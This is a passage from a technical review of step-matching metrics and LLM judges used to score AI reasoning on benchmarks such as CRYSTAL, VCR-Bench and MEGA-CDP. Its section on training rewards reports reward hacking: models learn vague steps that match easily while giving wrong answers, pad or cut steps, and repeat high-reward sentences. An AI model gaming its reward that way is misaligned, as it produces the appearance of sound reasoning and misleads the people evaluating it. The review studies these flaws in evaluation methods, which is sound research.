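and averaged these scores over the whole chain. A model that copies one reference step five times gets a perfect average. A step at right angles to everything in the reference still gets 0.5. ROSCOE has 18 measures, and others among them cover some of these gaps. One searches for missing steps by finding the reference step with the poorest counterpart in the model's chain, which would expose the five copies. Another searches for redundant steps by finding the generated step with the poorest counterpart in the reference, so it treats whatever the reference lacks as unnecessary.

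### How CRYSTAL's references came about

*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) uses one-to-one matching in CRYSTAL, a benchmark of 6,372 questions about images. Nearly half are math problems with a diagram, and about a third are school science questions. The references are ordered lists without edges, so the script can't use premises to align steps. It must use similarity of wording both to choose which steps to compare and to determine whether they match.

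To write the references, four language models from different developers received each question, its image and the correct answer, and listed the steps that lead to that answer. This usually produced 20 to 60 candidate steps per question. A script embedded the steps, linked every pair with a similarity of at least 0.45, treated each linked group as one step and kept its most typical wording. A fifth model then checked the list for contradictions, gaps and claims that the image didn't support, and a human annotator checked it again. Fewer than 5 per cent of the questions needed another round.

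The finished references have 11.6 steps on average and range from 3 to 42. Part of the length comes from how the script combines the lists. Barrios and Jin compare the grouping to a vote, but they mention no rule that drops a step proposed by only one model. Without such a rule, the reference is closer to the union of four solutions than to the steps they share.

### How many of the matches are right

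Barrios and Jin compare a model's steps with these references using the all-distilroberta-v1 encoder, a cut-off of 0.35 and greedy assignment. They tried four encoders and five cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.50 on five models. The chosen encoder gave an average F1 of 0.520, compared with 0.471 to 0.479 for the others. Changing the cut-off moved F1 by only two or three percentage points, and the ranking of the models was the same in all 20 combinations.

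A higher F1 is no reason to prefer an encoder, because a function that accepted every pair would have the highest F1. Barrios and Jin argue that the stable ranking of models across encoders is indirect evidence of accuracy, since unreliable encoders would produce different rankings. But F1 also depends heavily on how many steps a model writes, which doesn't change with the encoder, so the ranking could be stable even if the encoders match steps inaccurately.

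Their comparison with human judgement is better evidence. An annotator who couldn't see the encoder's scores judged 100 pairs of steps, chosen to include many borderline cases:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Encoder's verdict | Pairs the annotator judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 47 | No match | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 19 | Match | 13 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 25 | Match | 16 |
| 0.70 and above | 9 | Match | 8 |

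The encoder and the annotator agreed on 84 of the 100 pairs. Barrios and Jin report a kappa of 0.534, but these counts give about 0.68. All 16 disagreements were false matches, so the annotator rejected 30 per cent of the pairs that the encoder accepted. Barrios and Jin stress that the encoder produced no false matches below 0.35, but this is true by definition, because the encoder accepts no pairs below that cut-off. The annotator also rejected all 47 pairs below it, so the cut-off caused no false non-matches in this sample.

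Raising the cut-off would hardly help. At 0.50, 10 of the 34 accepted pairs (29 per cent) would still be wrong, and the higher cut-off would exclude 13 correct ones. Between 0.35 and 0.70, a higher cosine didn't make a match more likely to be right. Only the pairs above 0.70 look better, and there are just nine of them.

The error rate in normal use could be lower, because greedy assignment tends to keep the most similar pairs. It could be higher for some models, because the sampled pairs came from only three of the 20 models Barrios and Jin tested.

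### Do models "cherry-pick" their steps?

F1 ranged from 0.215 to 0.773 across the 20 models, and answer accuracy from 24.66 to 57.99 per cent. The table lists ten of the models, ordered by the number of steps they generated. The third column shows that number divided by the average length of the references.

| Model | Steps | Steps / 11.6 | Recall | Precision | F1 | Answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
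| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.10 | 1.47 | 0.765 | 0.701 | 0.673 | 53.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.56 | 0.91 | 0.704 | 0.819 | 0.718 | 49.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.57 | 0.65 | 0.669 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 55.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.37 | 0.64 | 0.590 | 0.827 | 0.659 | 57.66 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.72 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.878 | 0.618 | 28.65 |
| GPT-5 | 5.29 | 0.46 | 0.479 | 0.925 | 0.612 | 57.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 4.64 | 0.40 | 0.416 | 0.974 | 0.564 | 47.35 |
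| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 3.94 | 0.34 | 0.370 | 0.961 | 0.512 | 24.66 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.75 | 0.32 | 0.325 | 0.895 | 0.432 | 37.61 |
| MiniCPM-v2.6-8B | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0.134 | 0.709 | 0.215 | 25.54 |

Precision was higher than recall for 19 of the 20 models. Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking, meaning that models generate a few safe steps and leave out the rest of the reasoning. They consider it a sign that training doesn't encourage transparent reasoning.

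One-to-one matching makes most of this pattern unavoidable. Each generated step can match at most one reference step, so if a model writes n steps and the reference has g, recall can't exceed n/g. When at least one step matches, precision divided by recall is g/n, regardless of what the steps contain. Precision on such a question is therefore higher than recall exactly when the model wrote fewer steps than the reference has. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one exception among the 20 models, is also the only one that wrote more than 11.6 steps on average.

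For 18 of the 20 models, recall is within 0.05 of the value in the third column, so their low recall measures little besides how many steps they wrote. Recall is sometimes slightly higher than that value, as for GPT-5, because the ceiling applies to each question, while the third column is a ratio of averages. Suppose a model writes five steps for each of two questions whose references have 6 and 18 steps. Dividing the averages gives 5/12, or 0.42, but the average of the two ceilings is 0.56.

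The number of steps written depends partly on the prompts. A published prompt for generating the references described 15 to 20 items as typical, while the prompt for the models under test called for enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". Some reference steps are filler, such as "Return the numeric value" or a note that the question is multiple-choice. A model that followed its instructions would omit these steps and lose recall.

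One of the paper's examples of cherry-picking is a geometry problem about three equal squares, each partly shaded. Qwen3-VL-32B calculated that each shaded area is a quarter of its square and correctly concluded that all three areas are equal. All six of its steps matched, but the reference has 31, so recall was 6/31, or 0.194, the highest possible for six steps. Barrios and Jin object that the model skipped the midpoints, diagonals and congruent triangles. A teacher might want to see some of those, but few teachers would consider the solution only one-fifth complete.

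Their reading still has some support. MiniCPM wrote 1.31 steps on average, which gives a reader almost nothing to check. Three of the four commercial models show the same pattern, although no commercial model helped to write the references. Barrios and Jin also cite Gemini's recall of 0.765 as proof that a model can cover most of a reference. The clearest signs of missing content come from the two models that wrote the most. Gemini wrote more than enough steps on average to cover the references but still missed nearly a quarter of the reference steps, and Qwen3-VL-32B fell well short of its ceiling.

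The word "cherry-picking" also implies that models withhold the steps they are unsure of. One could test this by asking the same models for as many steps as the reference contains and checking whether precision falls.

Precision also has a ceiling of g/n when the model writes more steps than the reference has. Gemma3-12B wrote eight steps about a chart whose reference has six, so its precision could not exceed 6/8, or 0.75. It scored 0.75 even though it got an average and one year's value badly wrong. Barrios and Jin attribute the score to these two errors, but eight perfect steps would have received the same score.

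### High precision with wrong answers

LLaVA-v1.6-7B matched 96 per cent of its steps but answered fewer than 25 per cent of the questions correctly. Some of this gap may be legitimate, because many reference steps describe the image, and a model can describe a diagram correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion.

False matches probably explain another part. If 30 per cent of LLaVA's matches were false, the rate the annotator found, only about 67 per cent of its steps would really match. At the top band's error rate of one in nine, about 85 per cent would.

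Long references make false matches more likely because each generated step is compared with every reference step. Suppose a wrong step has a 10 per cent chance of passing the cut-off against any one reference step. If the chances are independent, it has a 72 per cent chance of matching at least one of 12 reference steps. EntailmentBank aligns steps by their premises, so each generated step is compared with only one reference step.

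Faulty reasoning can get perfect precision under this kind of matching. In one problem, segments AD, BD and CD are equal, and the task is to find an angle, which is 90°. MiniCPM generated three steps: a claim that triangle ABD is equilateral because two of its sides are equal, a deduction from this that its angles are 60°, and a remark about regular hexagons. Each step matched a step in the 25-step reference, so the model's precision was 1.000.

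### The ordering penalty

Barrios and Jin also check whether matched steps come in the same order as in the reference. They sort the matches by reference position, read off the positions in the model's answer, and find the longest subsequence that never goes backwards. If the positions are 1, 3, 2, 4, the longest such subsequence has three members (1, 3, 4), and the ratio is 3/4. The adjusted score is

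ordered F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ratio)

so even a completely reversed chain keeps more than 70 per cent of its F1. GPT-5-mini had a ratio of 0.560, which lowered its F1 from 0.773 to 0.670.

Of the four models with the highest F1, only Qwen3-VL-8B had a ratio above 0.6, and Barrios and Jin conclude that models fail to organise their reasoning. Seven steps in random order have an average ratio of 0.50, and five have 0.56. GPT-5-mini, with about seven matches per question, and GPT-5, with about five and a ratio of 0.636, were both only slightly above chance.

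These models are unlikely to be writing their steps in nearly random order, since they still answer more than half the questions correctly. Observations about an image often have no natural order, so a solution can mention the dog's head before or after its leash. A step matched to the wrong partner also adds a random position to the sequence. The ratio may reflect these two effects more than any disorder in the reasoning.

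### How much the cut-off can matter

CRYSTAL's scores barely changed between cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.50, but scores aren't this stable everywhere. *MC-SEARCH* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia texts and images. Its references list the piece of evidence needed at each step, and the score is the share of steps for which the model retrieved that evidence. The similarity function therefore compares retrieved evidence with reference evidence, not sentences of reasoning.

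At first only the exact item counted. Ning and colleagues then accepted any item whose embedding was similar enough to the right one:

| Type of question and model | Exact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.59 | 35.59 | 38.05 | 41.26 |
| Text only, Gemini Flash | 13.33 | 26.86 | 28.78 | 30.97 |
| Starting from an image, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.90 | 38.74 | 40.48 | 42.87 |
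| Starting from an image, Gemini Flash | 25.03 | 43.19 | 45.04 | 47.42 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on text-only questions nearly doubled, and most of the rise came from the first small relaxation of the cut-off. On questions that start from an image, Pro was slightly ahead with exact matching, but Flash was ahead at every other cut-off.

Ning and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that models often find related material when they miss the exact item. That seems right, but related material may not be enough. Two passages from one article about a car can have very similar embeddings even though only one gives the engine size. Without a human check of the newly accepted items, the true score could be anywhere between the first and last scores in a row.

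### When the match score becomes a training reward

Researchers also use step matching to train models. In the reinforcement learning method GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

A reward for the final answer alone can't distinguish between two correct answers with different reasoning. Adding a match score can.

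In CRYSTAL, Barrios and Jin set the reward to 0.65 + 0.35 × F1 for a correct answer and 0.3 × 0.35 × F1 for a wrong one, where F1 is the step-matching score. A correct answer with no matching steps gets 0.65, and a wrong answer with perfectly matching steps gets only 0.105. They call the reward multiplicative because the step score's multiplier depends on whether the answer is correct.

Barrios and Jin compute the F1 in this formula differently from the benchmark's F1. They replaced the encoder with word overlap because running it inside the training program was slow and unstable. Two steps match if the number of words they share, divided by the geometric mean of their lengths, is above 0.3. For the reference step "The radius of the circle is 5", the step "Identify the radius of the circle" shares five words and scores 0.77, though it doesn't give the radius. "The answer to the question is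 in the picture" shares only "the", twice, and "is", but it scores 0.38 and also matches. It wouldn't match if the script removed common words, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with several rewards and evaluated the results with the encoder:

| Reward | Answers right (%) | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.85 | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 |
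| Answer and format only | 44.30 | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 |
| Weighted sum of format, answer and F1 | 44.92 | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 |
| Multiplicative | 41.40 | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| Multiplicative, with curriculum | 47.52 | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 |

The curriculum first rewards the model only for answers and format, then adds the step score, starting with questions that have short references. It had the best accuracy and tied for the best F1 with the multiplicative reward used without a curriculum. Without the curriculum, the multiplicative reward improved accuracy less than rewarding answers alone did.

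Barrios and Jin conclude that an additive reward lets a model earn points by guessing answers and ignoring the steps. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. For correct answers, the multiplicative reward is also a sum of an answer term and a step term. The additive version also rescaled F1 within each batch. Its training broke down by training step 1,500, but so did training that rewarded only answers and format, which had no step term.

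The effect on InternVL3.5-4B was larger. Its accuracy rose from 37.61 to 45.76 per cent and its F1 from 0.432 to 0.833. It went from 3.75 steps per question to 9.49, and its recall rose from 0.325 to 0.811, again almost exactly the number of steps divided by 11.6. Precision stayed at about 0.90 even though the model wrote two and a half times as many steps, which is some evidence against the idea that it had been leaving out its weaker ones. It may instead have learned to write steps that match easily.

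The paper's examples suggest this happened at least sometimes. One problem asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and contains an inscribed circle of radius 5. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL gave the diameter, width and length and correctly answered 200. After training, it wrote "Observe the circle", "Identify the radius of the circle", "Determine the width of the rectangle" and three similar steps, and answered 100. The encoder accepted all six steps, so precision was 1.000, the same as before training. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that word overlap can't check a calculation, and in this example the encoder didn't check it either.

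**Rewarding recall.** In *R1-VL*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 extract the key steps from each reference solution and list several ways of writing each one, such as "6/3 = 2" and "6 divided by 3 equals 2". If k is the share of key steps that appear in the model's answer, a correct answer earns 1 + 0.1k and a wrong one earns 0.1k. Training with this additive reward worked. But the reward does not penalize extra steps, so a model could increase its reward by listing every equation that might be relevant, up to the length limit.

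The factor of 0.1 gives less protection than it seems to. If all the answers in a group are wrong and would otherwise get the same reward, their rewards differ only because of k, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. Four wrong answers with k values of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 get the same advantages as with a factor of 1.

The evidence that matching itself helped is also weak. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with images, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.4 with the key-step reward and, in a separate comparison, 62.3 with a reward for the answer alone. This 0.1-point difference is smaller than the difference between the two comparisons' scores before reinforcement learning (61.2 and 61.7). Adding a reward for well-structured answers raised the result to 63.5.

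**Rewarding precision.** Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare the result of each generated step with the results in one reference solution, in order and one to one. The match score is the share of generated steps that match, and it counts only if the final answer is right. With R for that share, a correct and properly formatted answer whose last step agrees with it earns

0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × R × 1.15

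Irrelevant steps lower this reward, but missing steps don't. A model that writes a single step containing only the final answer can get the maximum of about 1.21 if the reference has a step with that result. A careful solution in which six of eight steps match gets about 1.00. The complete training method improved accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on average across the reported comparisons, but it also included supervised training and error-finding exercises, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the match score alone.

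Studies have already reported models exploiting step rewards. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites studies in which models learned to add many correct but unnecessary steps, or to write hardly any, without answering more questions correctly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a model that learned to write true but uninformative sentences. These cases involved learned scorers rather than references, but models could exploit a similarity function in the same ways if it missed the same faults.

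*VAGEN* (2025) comes closer to reference matching. It trains agents to act in visual environments, and a program compares a structured version of their reasoning with a reference and calculates an F1 score. The agents tended to repeat sentences that had earned high rewards, even in situations where they didn't fit, so *VAGEN* penalizes an agent's most frequent sentences. This can also penalize correct reasoning, since some problems need the same sentence more than once. In STREET's puzzle about geometric figures, for example, position 1 has figure B twice.

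## Asking a language model whether two steps match

CRYSTAL's encoder accepted all six steps of a solution that got a rectangle's area wrong, because an encoder can't check a calculation. A large language model, usually called the judge when used for matching, can try to check it. The benchmark's script sends the judge the question, the reference steps, the generated steps and instructions on what counts as a match, and the judge returns a verdict on each step.

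The instructions can cover cases that the other similarity functions get wrong. They can specify that "half of 48 is 24" and "48 / 2 = 24" are the same step, and that a step with a changed number, a wrong name or a missing "not" doesn't match. The judge is also given the question, so it can identify "she" as Natalia. Steps that are pure formulas don't need a judge if a test like the one in *PRISM-Physics* can compare them, but no such test exists for explanations in words. The drawback is that σ now depends on a page of written instructions, which may be quite different for two benchmarks that both report "recall" and "precision".

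### Different questions for recall and precision

*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,034 questions about videos. Gemini 2.0 drafted the reference steps, people checked them, and GPT-4o served as judge. Each question has about four reference steps, most of which describe something visible in the video.

For recall, GPT-4o takes each reference step and decides whether the model's output contains it. For precision, it divides the output into steps and decides whether each one is accurate, given the reference:

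- recall = reference steps found in the output / all reference steps
- precision = correct generated steps / (correct + incorrect generated steps)

The precision question is looser, since a step can be accurate without matching any reference step. If a model solving Natalia's problem remarks that she sold fewer clips in May than in April, the remark is correct but absent from the reference. According to the main text of *VCR-Bench*, such a step is irrelevant and is excluded from the fraction. But the prompt given to GPT-4o allows a step that is absent from the reference to "be viewed as matched" if its logic is valid, it contradicts nothing in the reference and it helps to solve the problem.

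Neither question requires one-to-one matching. One long sentence can cover several reference steps, and several generated steps can agree with the same reference step, so length doesn't cap the scores as it does in CRYSTAL. Length still affects the scores somewhat, because the judge decides where one step ends and the next begins. If a solution contains one error, precision is 5/6 (0.83) when the judge divides the solution into 6 steps and 11/12 (0.92) when it divides the same text into 12.

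*THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) uses the same two-way scheme for 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge. The precision prompt has four labels: "Match", "Reasonable" for a valid step that isn't in the reference, "Wrong", and "N/A" for background information. The formula divides the number of matching steps by the total number of steps.

The next table applies these rules to a ten-step solution. Five of the steps match the reference, two are valid but absent from it, one is wrong, and two are background.

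| Rule | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| VCR-Bench, main text | 5 / (5 + 1) | 0.83 |
| VCR-Bench, prompt | (5 + 2) / (5 + 2 + 1) | 0.88 |
| THINK-Bench, formula read literally | 5 / 10 | 0.50 |
| THINK-Bench, if "Reasonable" counts as correct and background drops out | (5 + 2) / (5 + 2 + 1) | 0.88 |

The last row is probably closer than the third to what Li and colleagues did. Eight of their eleven models scored above 83 per cent on precision, which would be surprisingly high if every background remark lowered a model's score.

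### One step under several instructions

Judges' instructions also differ on how close a match has to be. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 questions about images and videos, and labels each reference step as knowledge, perception, reasoning or a mixture. Its judge, Qwen3-32B, receives one reference step at a time, along with all the generated steps. It picks the most similar generated step and returns "MATCH", "PARTIAL" or "MISMATCH".

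*DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out an office procedure, such as how to dispute a duplicate charge, from company documents, emails and chats. GPT-4o judges whether steps match. The human annotators who checked its judgments had to match steps that express the same underlying action, even if phrased differently, and use each reference step only once.

If the reference step is "Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May" and a model writes "In May she sold 48 / 2 clips", the model's step has the right calculation but not its result.

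| Instructions | Relevant criterion | Verdict on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| VCR-Bench, recall | All details must match, including the specific value | Unmatched |
| THINK-Bench, recall | Equivalent numerical transformations match | Matched |
| MM-THEBench | Omitting an important intermediate result makes a match partial | Partial |
| DRFLOW, human annotators | Same underlying action | Matched, if the reference step is still free |

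Even the first verdict is debatable. VCR-Bench's prompt also accepts a reference step that the solution directly entails, and 48 / 2 entails 24.

A judge may not follow its instructions literally. In one VCR-Bench example, the model must say in which month a woman runs her second race. The reference places the two race scenes at 0:05 and 0:08. The model placed them at 0:04 and 0:07 and described the second as a hurdles race. GPT-4o accepted both steps and gave full recall, although its prompt requires every detail to match. The verdict is sensible, because one second makes no difference to the month. But the prompt doesn't specify a tolerance, so another judge could reject both steps and follow the prompt more closely.

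Huang and colleagues give half credit for a partly correct final answer but don't specify how to count a partly matching step. If two of four reference steps match fully and the other two match partially, recall could be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether partial matches get no credit, half credit or full credit.

The judge in MM-THEBench picks at most one generated step for each reference step, and a question has only 4.17 reference steps on average. If precision counts only the steps the judge picks, it has the same ceiling for long answers as in CRYSTAL. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking and GPT-5 had almost the same recall (58.34 and 59.19 per cent), but their precision was 23.38 and 39.56 per cent. Dividing recall by precision and multiplying by 4.17 suggests that Qwen's reasoning had about ten steps and GPT-5's about six. This difference in length is partly because OpenAI hides GPT-5's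 reasoning, so the judge received only the explanation in GPT-5's answer but received Qwen's raw reasoning. Precision in this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many of a model's steps are true.

### How often judges agree with people

Huang and colleagues had human experts judge 300 randomly chosen instances that the model had also judged. Accuracy on final answers differed by less than one percentage point. For steps, they report only that the deviations were small and consistent.

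A small difference between totals is only limited evidence that a judge's verdicts are correct, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepts 10 steps out of 100 and wrongly rejects 10 others, its total of accepted steps is exactly right even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

*DRFLOW* gives more detail. Three annotators matched steps in the workflows that two agents, both running on GPT-5.2, had produced for 10 tasks. This came to 250 decisions:

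- All three annotators agreed on 143 of them (57.2 per cent).
- At least two agreed on 244 (97.6 per cent).
- Fleiss' kappa was 0.663.

Annotators had to match each generated step to one of about a dozen reference steps or to none, so full agreement was harder to reach than on a yes-or-no question. Still, they often disagreed about which steps matched even with written guidelines, and we should not expect a language model judge to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

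Khondaker and colleagues then compared the annotators' average F1 for each workflow with the judge's. The correlation was 0.883 and the average difference was 0.063. With 20 workflows, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.72 and 0.95 from sampling error alone. They note that earlier studies disagree on whether language models can stand in for human evaluators, and take their result as evidence that the models can.

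As with the totals in *MM-THEBench*, the judge's and annotators' verdicts can give the same F1 even when they differ on individual steps. Suppose a workflow and its reference have ten steps each. If the annotators accept only the first five generated steps as matches and the judge accepts only the last five, both sets of verdicts give an F1 of 0.5, even though they disagree on every step.

The average difference of 0.063 matters most for close comparisons. With GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's standard tasks, the two agents' F1 scores differed by nearly ten percentage points (63.90 against 54.17). Random errors by the judge would mostly cancel over 50 tasks, so this gap is probably real. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on a harder version of the tasks, the gap was 0.24 points, which is too small to rank the agents.

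### Scores instead of verdicts: clinical pathways

A judge can also grade how similar two steps are. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in MEGA-CDP, a benchmark that tests whether models follow medical guidelines in the right order.

GPT-5.2 turned 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees. Each branching point is a condition a doctor has to check, and each end point is a decision. Every path from the root to an end point became a reference pathway, and GPT-5.2 wrote a patient description to fit it. This produced 42,353 cases, and the test set has 7,458. In a sample from 500 guidelines, checks found problems in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the pathways and 1 per cent of the patient descriptions.

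In the simpler version of the task, a model receives the guideline and the patient's description, then writes its steps and a decision. In the other version, it has to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, and its questions count as its steps.

The judge compares each generated step with the reference steps and scores, from 1 to 5, how well the generated step covers the same decision point and preserves the guideline's logic. It does this five times, and a script averages the scores and rescales them to between 0 and 1. The penalty for pairing two steps is D = 1 − C, where C is the pair's rescaled average score.

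The script then aligns the two sequences by dynamic time warping, a method for comparing sequences of different lengths. An alignment starts with the first step of each sequence and ends with the last step of each. It moves forward one step at a time in one sequence or both, so it preserves the order and includes every step. The script picks the alignment with the lowest total cost and divides that total by the number of pairs, K:

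PCC = (sum of D over the aligned pairs) / K

PCC stands for pathway consistency cost, and lower is better. Suppose a reference has three steps, a model writes two, and the judge's scores are:

| | Generated step 1 | Generated step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference step 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reference step 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reference step 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

The alignment with the least mismatch pairs the first generated step with reference steps 1 and 2, and the second with reference step 3. The mismatches are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so PCC is 0.33. If the model wrote the two steps in reverse order, PCC would rise to 0.83. PCC therefore penalizes disorder much more heavily than CRYSTAL does, which is appropriate if a doctor has to rule out one condition before treating another.

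Chen and colleagues considered three scorers: GPT-5.4 Mini, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and BERTScore, which takes no instructions. They revised the scoring prompt until the scores agreed better with human review. They then analysed cut-offs to compare the scorers with human judgements on a sample. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest, so they used it for the main results.

Each scorer needs its own cut-off, as BLEURT's checkpoints do, because one scorer may give 0.8 to pairs that another gives 0.6.

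PCC uses no cut-off, but it still depends on the judge's scale. If a stricter judge scored every pair 0.1 lower, PCC would rise by about 0.1 for every model, even though the models hadn't changed. A PCC of 0.33 from GPT-5.4 Mini therefore doesn't mean the same as a PCC of 0.33 from Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues also measured how well the scorers agree by correlating their scores, but a correlation can't detect such a shift.

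PCC can be hard to interpret. Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one trained to reason at length and one not, made the right decision equally often (62.98 and 62.97 per cent), but their PCCs were 50.17 and 34.29 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may follow pathways less consistently. Another possible explanation is that these models write more steps. The alignment has to include every generated step, so a sound step with no counterpart in the reference is penalised just as a wrong one is.

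### Does the final answer influence the verdict?

A judge that is given the correct answer may be more likely to accept steps that lead to it. The instructions in *VCR-Bench* and *THINK-Bench* partly require this, since a step that isn't in the reference passes only if its conclusion supports the correct answer or is neutral towards it. This rule is reasonable when the answer key is right, but in the AQUA-RAT problem whose key gives 32,400 miles per minute instead of 9, it would give the judge a reason to reject the correct conversion.

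Qi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' step scores and their answer accuracy, and take this as confirmation that their method works. Good reasoning should lead to more right answers, but the reference solutions in their published examples also end by stating the answer. With about four steps per reference, a right answer alone can earn a quarter of the recall. The judge's knowledge of the answer could further strengthen the correlation.

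In MEGA-CDP the relation is much weaker. Across the 16 models in the simpler version of the task, the correlation between PCC and accuracy works out at −0.24, so models with lower PCC were only slightly more accurate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for *VCR-Bench*, because accuracy ranged from 5 to 57 per cent there and only from 58 to 76 per cent in MEGA-CDP, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Judging the same steps twice, once with the answer hidden, would directly measure the answer's influence on the judgements.

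### Vague steps and familiar models

A judge can find little to object to in a step that is smoothly written but vague. *DRFLOW* provides some indirect evidence of this through a separate score, in which GPT-4o checks whether an agent's cited sources support each step. Khondaker and colleagues compared two versions of the first step in preparing a patient for surgery. One tells staff to ask which language the patient prefers and closely follows the wording of the hospital's policy. The other also names the section of the record to open and mentions that this patient has asked for an interpreter. The second is more useful, but it contains more claims that can fail the check.

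They think this partly explains why their own agent, which writes more specific steps, scored slightly lower on factual support than its rival (87.84 against 89.80 per cent on average). They base this on a manual comparison of examples, and suspect that the agent's planning also contributed. In step matching, instructing the model to check every name and number would reduce the advantage of vague steps, but it would also lead the model to reject more matches over harmless differences like the one-second gap in the race video.

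Judges might also favour their own output. In *THINK-Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference solutions, judged the answers and was one of the eleven models tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. Claude ranked second on answer accuracy, fourth on recall and fifth on precision, so any bias was not large enough to put it first, but it might have ranked lower with a different judge.

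The evidence from MEGA-CDP is mixed. GPT-5.4 had the lowest PCC of any model in the simpler version, where the judge was from the same model family and GPT-5.2 had written the references. It ranked only tenth of 16 when it had to question the patient.

### Keeping verdicts stable

Most judges generate text partly at random, so the same pair of steps can get different verdicts on different runs. Huang and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves much of this randomness in place. Khondaker and colleagues warn that verdicts can vary and that companies can change the models behind their interfaces. When they repeated an experiment three times on 15 tasks, the F1 of the two GPT-5.2 agents had standard deviations of 6.19 and 10.27 percentage points. Some of this variation may have come from the agents behaving differently each time. Judging one saved set of outputs three times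 would isolate the judge's share.

Repeating each judgement, as in MEGA-CDP, reduces random errors. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent from run to run, the majority verdict of five runs is right 94 per cent of the time. Repetition does not correct errors that the judge makes in every run, such as always misreading a certain kind of step.

A company can change or withdraw a model that is available only through its interface, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B partly because a laboratory can run it on its own machines, so anyone can repeat the evaluation with the same judge.

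Several judges could correct each other's mistakes. Huang and colleagues propose a vote among three language models, one focused on reasoning and two that also take images as input. Their current judge takes only text, so it can't check picture details that a model mentions but the reference leaves out. A vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well share some.

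None of these remedies measures how often the verdicts are wrong, so people still need to label a sample, as Dalvi and colleagues did for BLEURT. Sensitivity and specificity would be more informative for a judge than a correlation between F1 scores. The sample should include steps from solutions with right answers and from solutions with wrong ones. Its size limits how small a change an audit can detect. With 300 labelled pairs and 80 per cent agreement, sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so an audit could detect a ten-point drop in a new judge version's agreement with people but could easily miss a two-point drop.

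## Whether steps without premises should count

In STREET, the similarity function σ varies by task, but it always skips steps that cite no premises. Ribeiro and colleagues explain in an appendix that they disregard these steps because most of them state supporting facts, such as "one hour has 60 minutes". This avoids penalizing a model that leaves such a fact implicit, but it also lets a model state a false fact or an unsupported conclusion without losing marks for that step.

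### What happens to the rest of the graph

The appendix doesn't specify whether the script deletes unanchored steps from both graphs or keeps them and ignores only their text. It also doesn't explain what happens to the edges from those steps to later ones. Ribeiro and colleagues' repository doesn't settle this either, and other people have asked for the missing scoring code. A November 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / amazon-science/street-reasoning issues and pull requests* lists three open questions about the evaluation code, including one about the code for graph similarity and accuracy.

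The difference matters in the AQUA-RAT sample about birds flying at 900 kilometres per hour. Its reference graph has 15 nodes (eight fragments of the question and seven steps) and 10 edges. Step (9), "To calculate the equivalent of miles in a kilometer", and step (12), "In 1 hour there are 60 minutes", cite no premises. Step (13), which converts the speed, cites step (12), but no step cites step (9).

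The next table gives the graph similarity for models that copy this reference, including its answer, with one change each.

| Change | Unanchored steps and their edges deleted | Steps kept, text ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out steps (9) and (12) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Cites the question, fragment (2), for step (12) | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Adds a false claim that cites nothing and that no step cites | 1.00 | 0.96 |
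| Writes in step (12) that a minute has 60 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting the steps together with their edges fits the stated purpose best, because a model can leave out the 60 minutes without a penalty only if both are deleted. If the script deleted step (12) but still compared complete lists of premises, step (13) would have three premises in the reference and two in the model's graph, so graph accuracy would be 0.

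But deletion makes the score depend on how a model cites a fact. In the second row, the model cites the question as a premise for the 60 minutes, which is reasonable because the question makes minutes relevant. The step is then no longer exempt, and since the reference lacks it, three edits count against the model.

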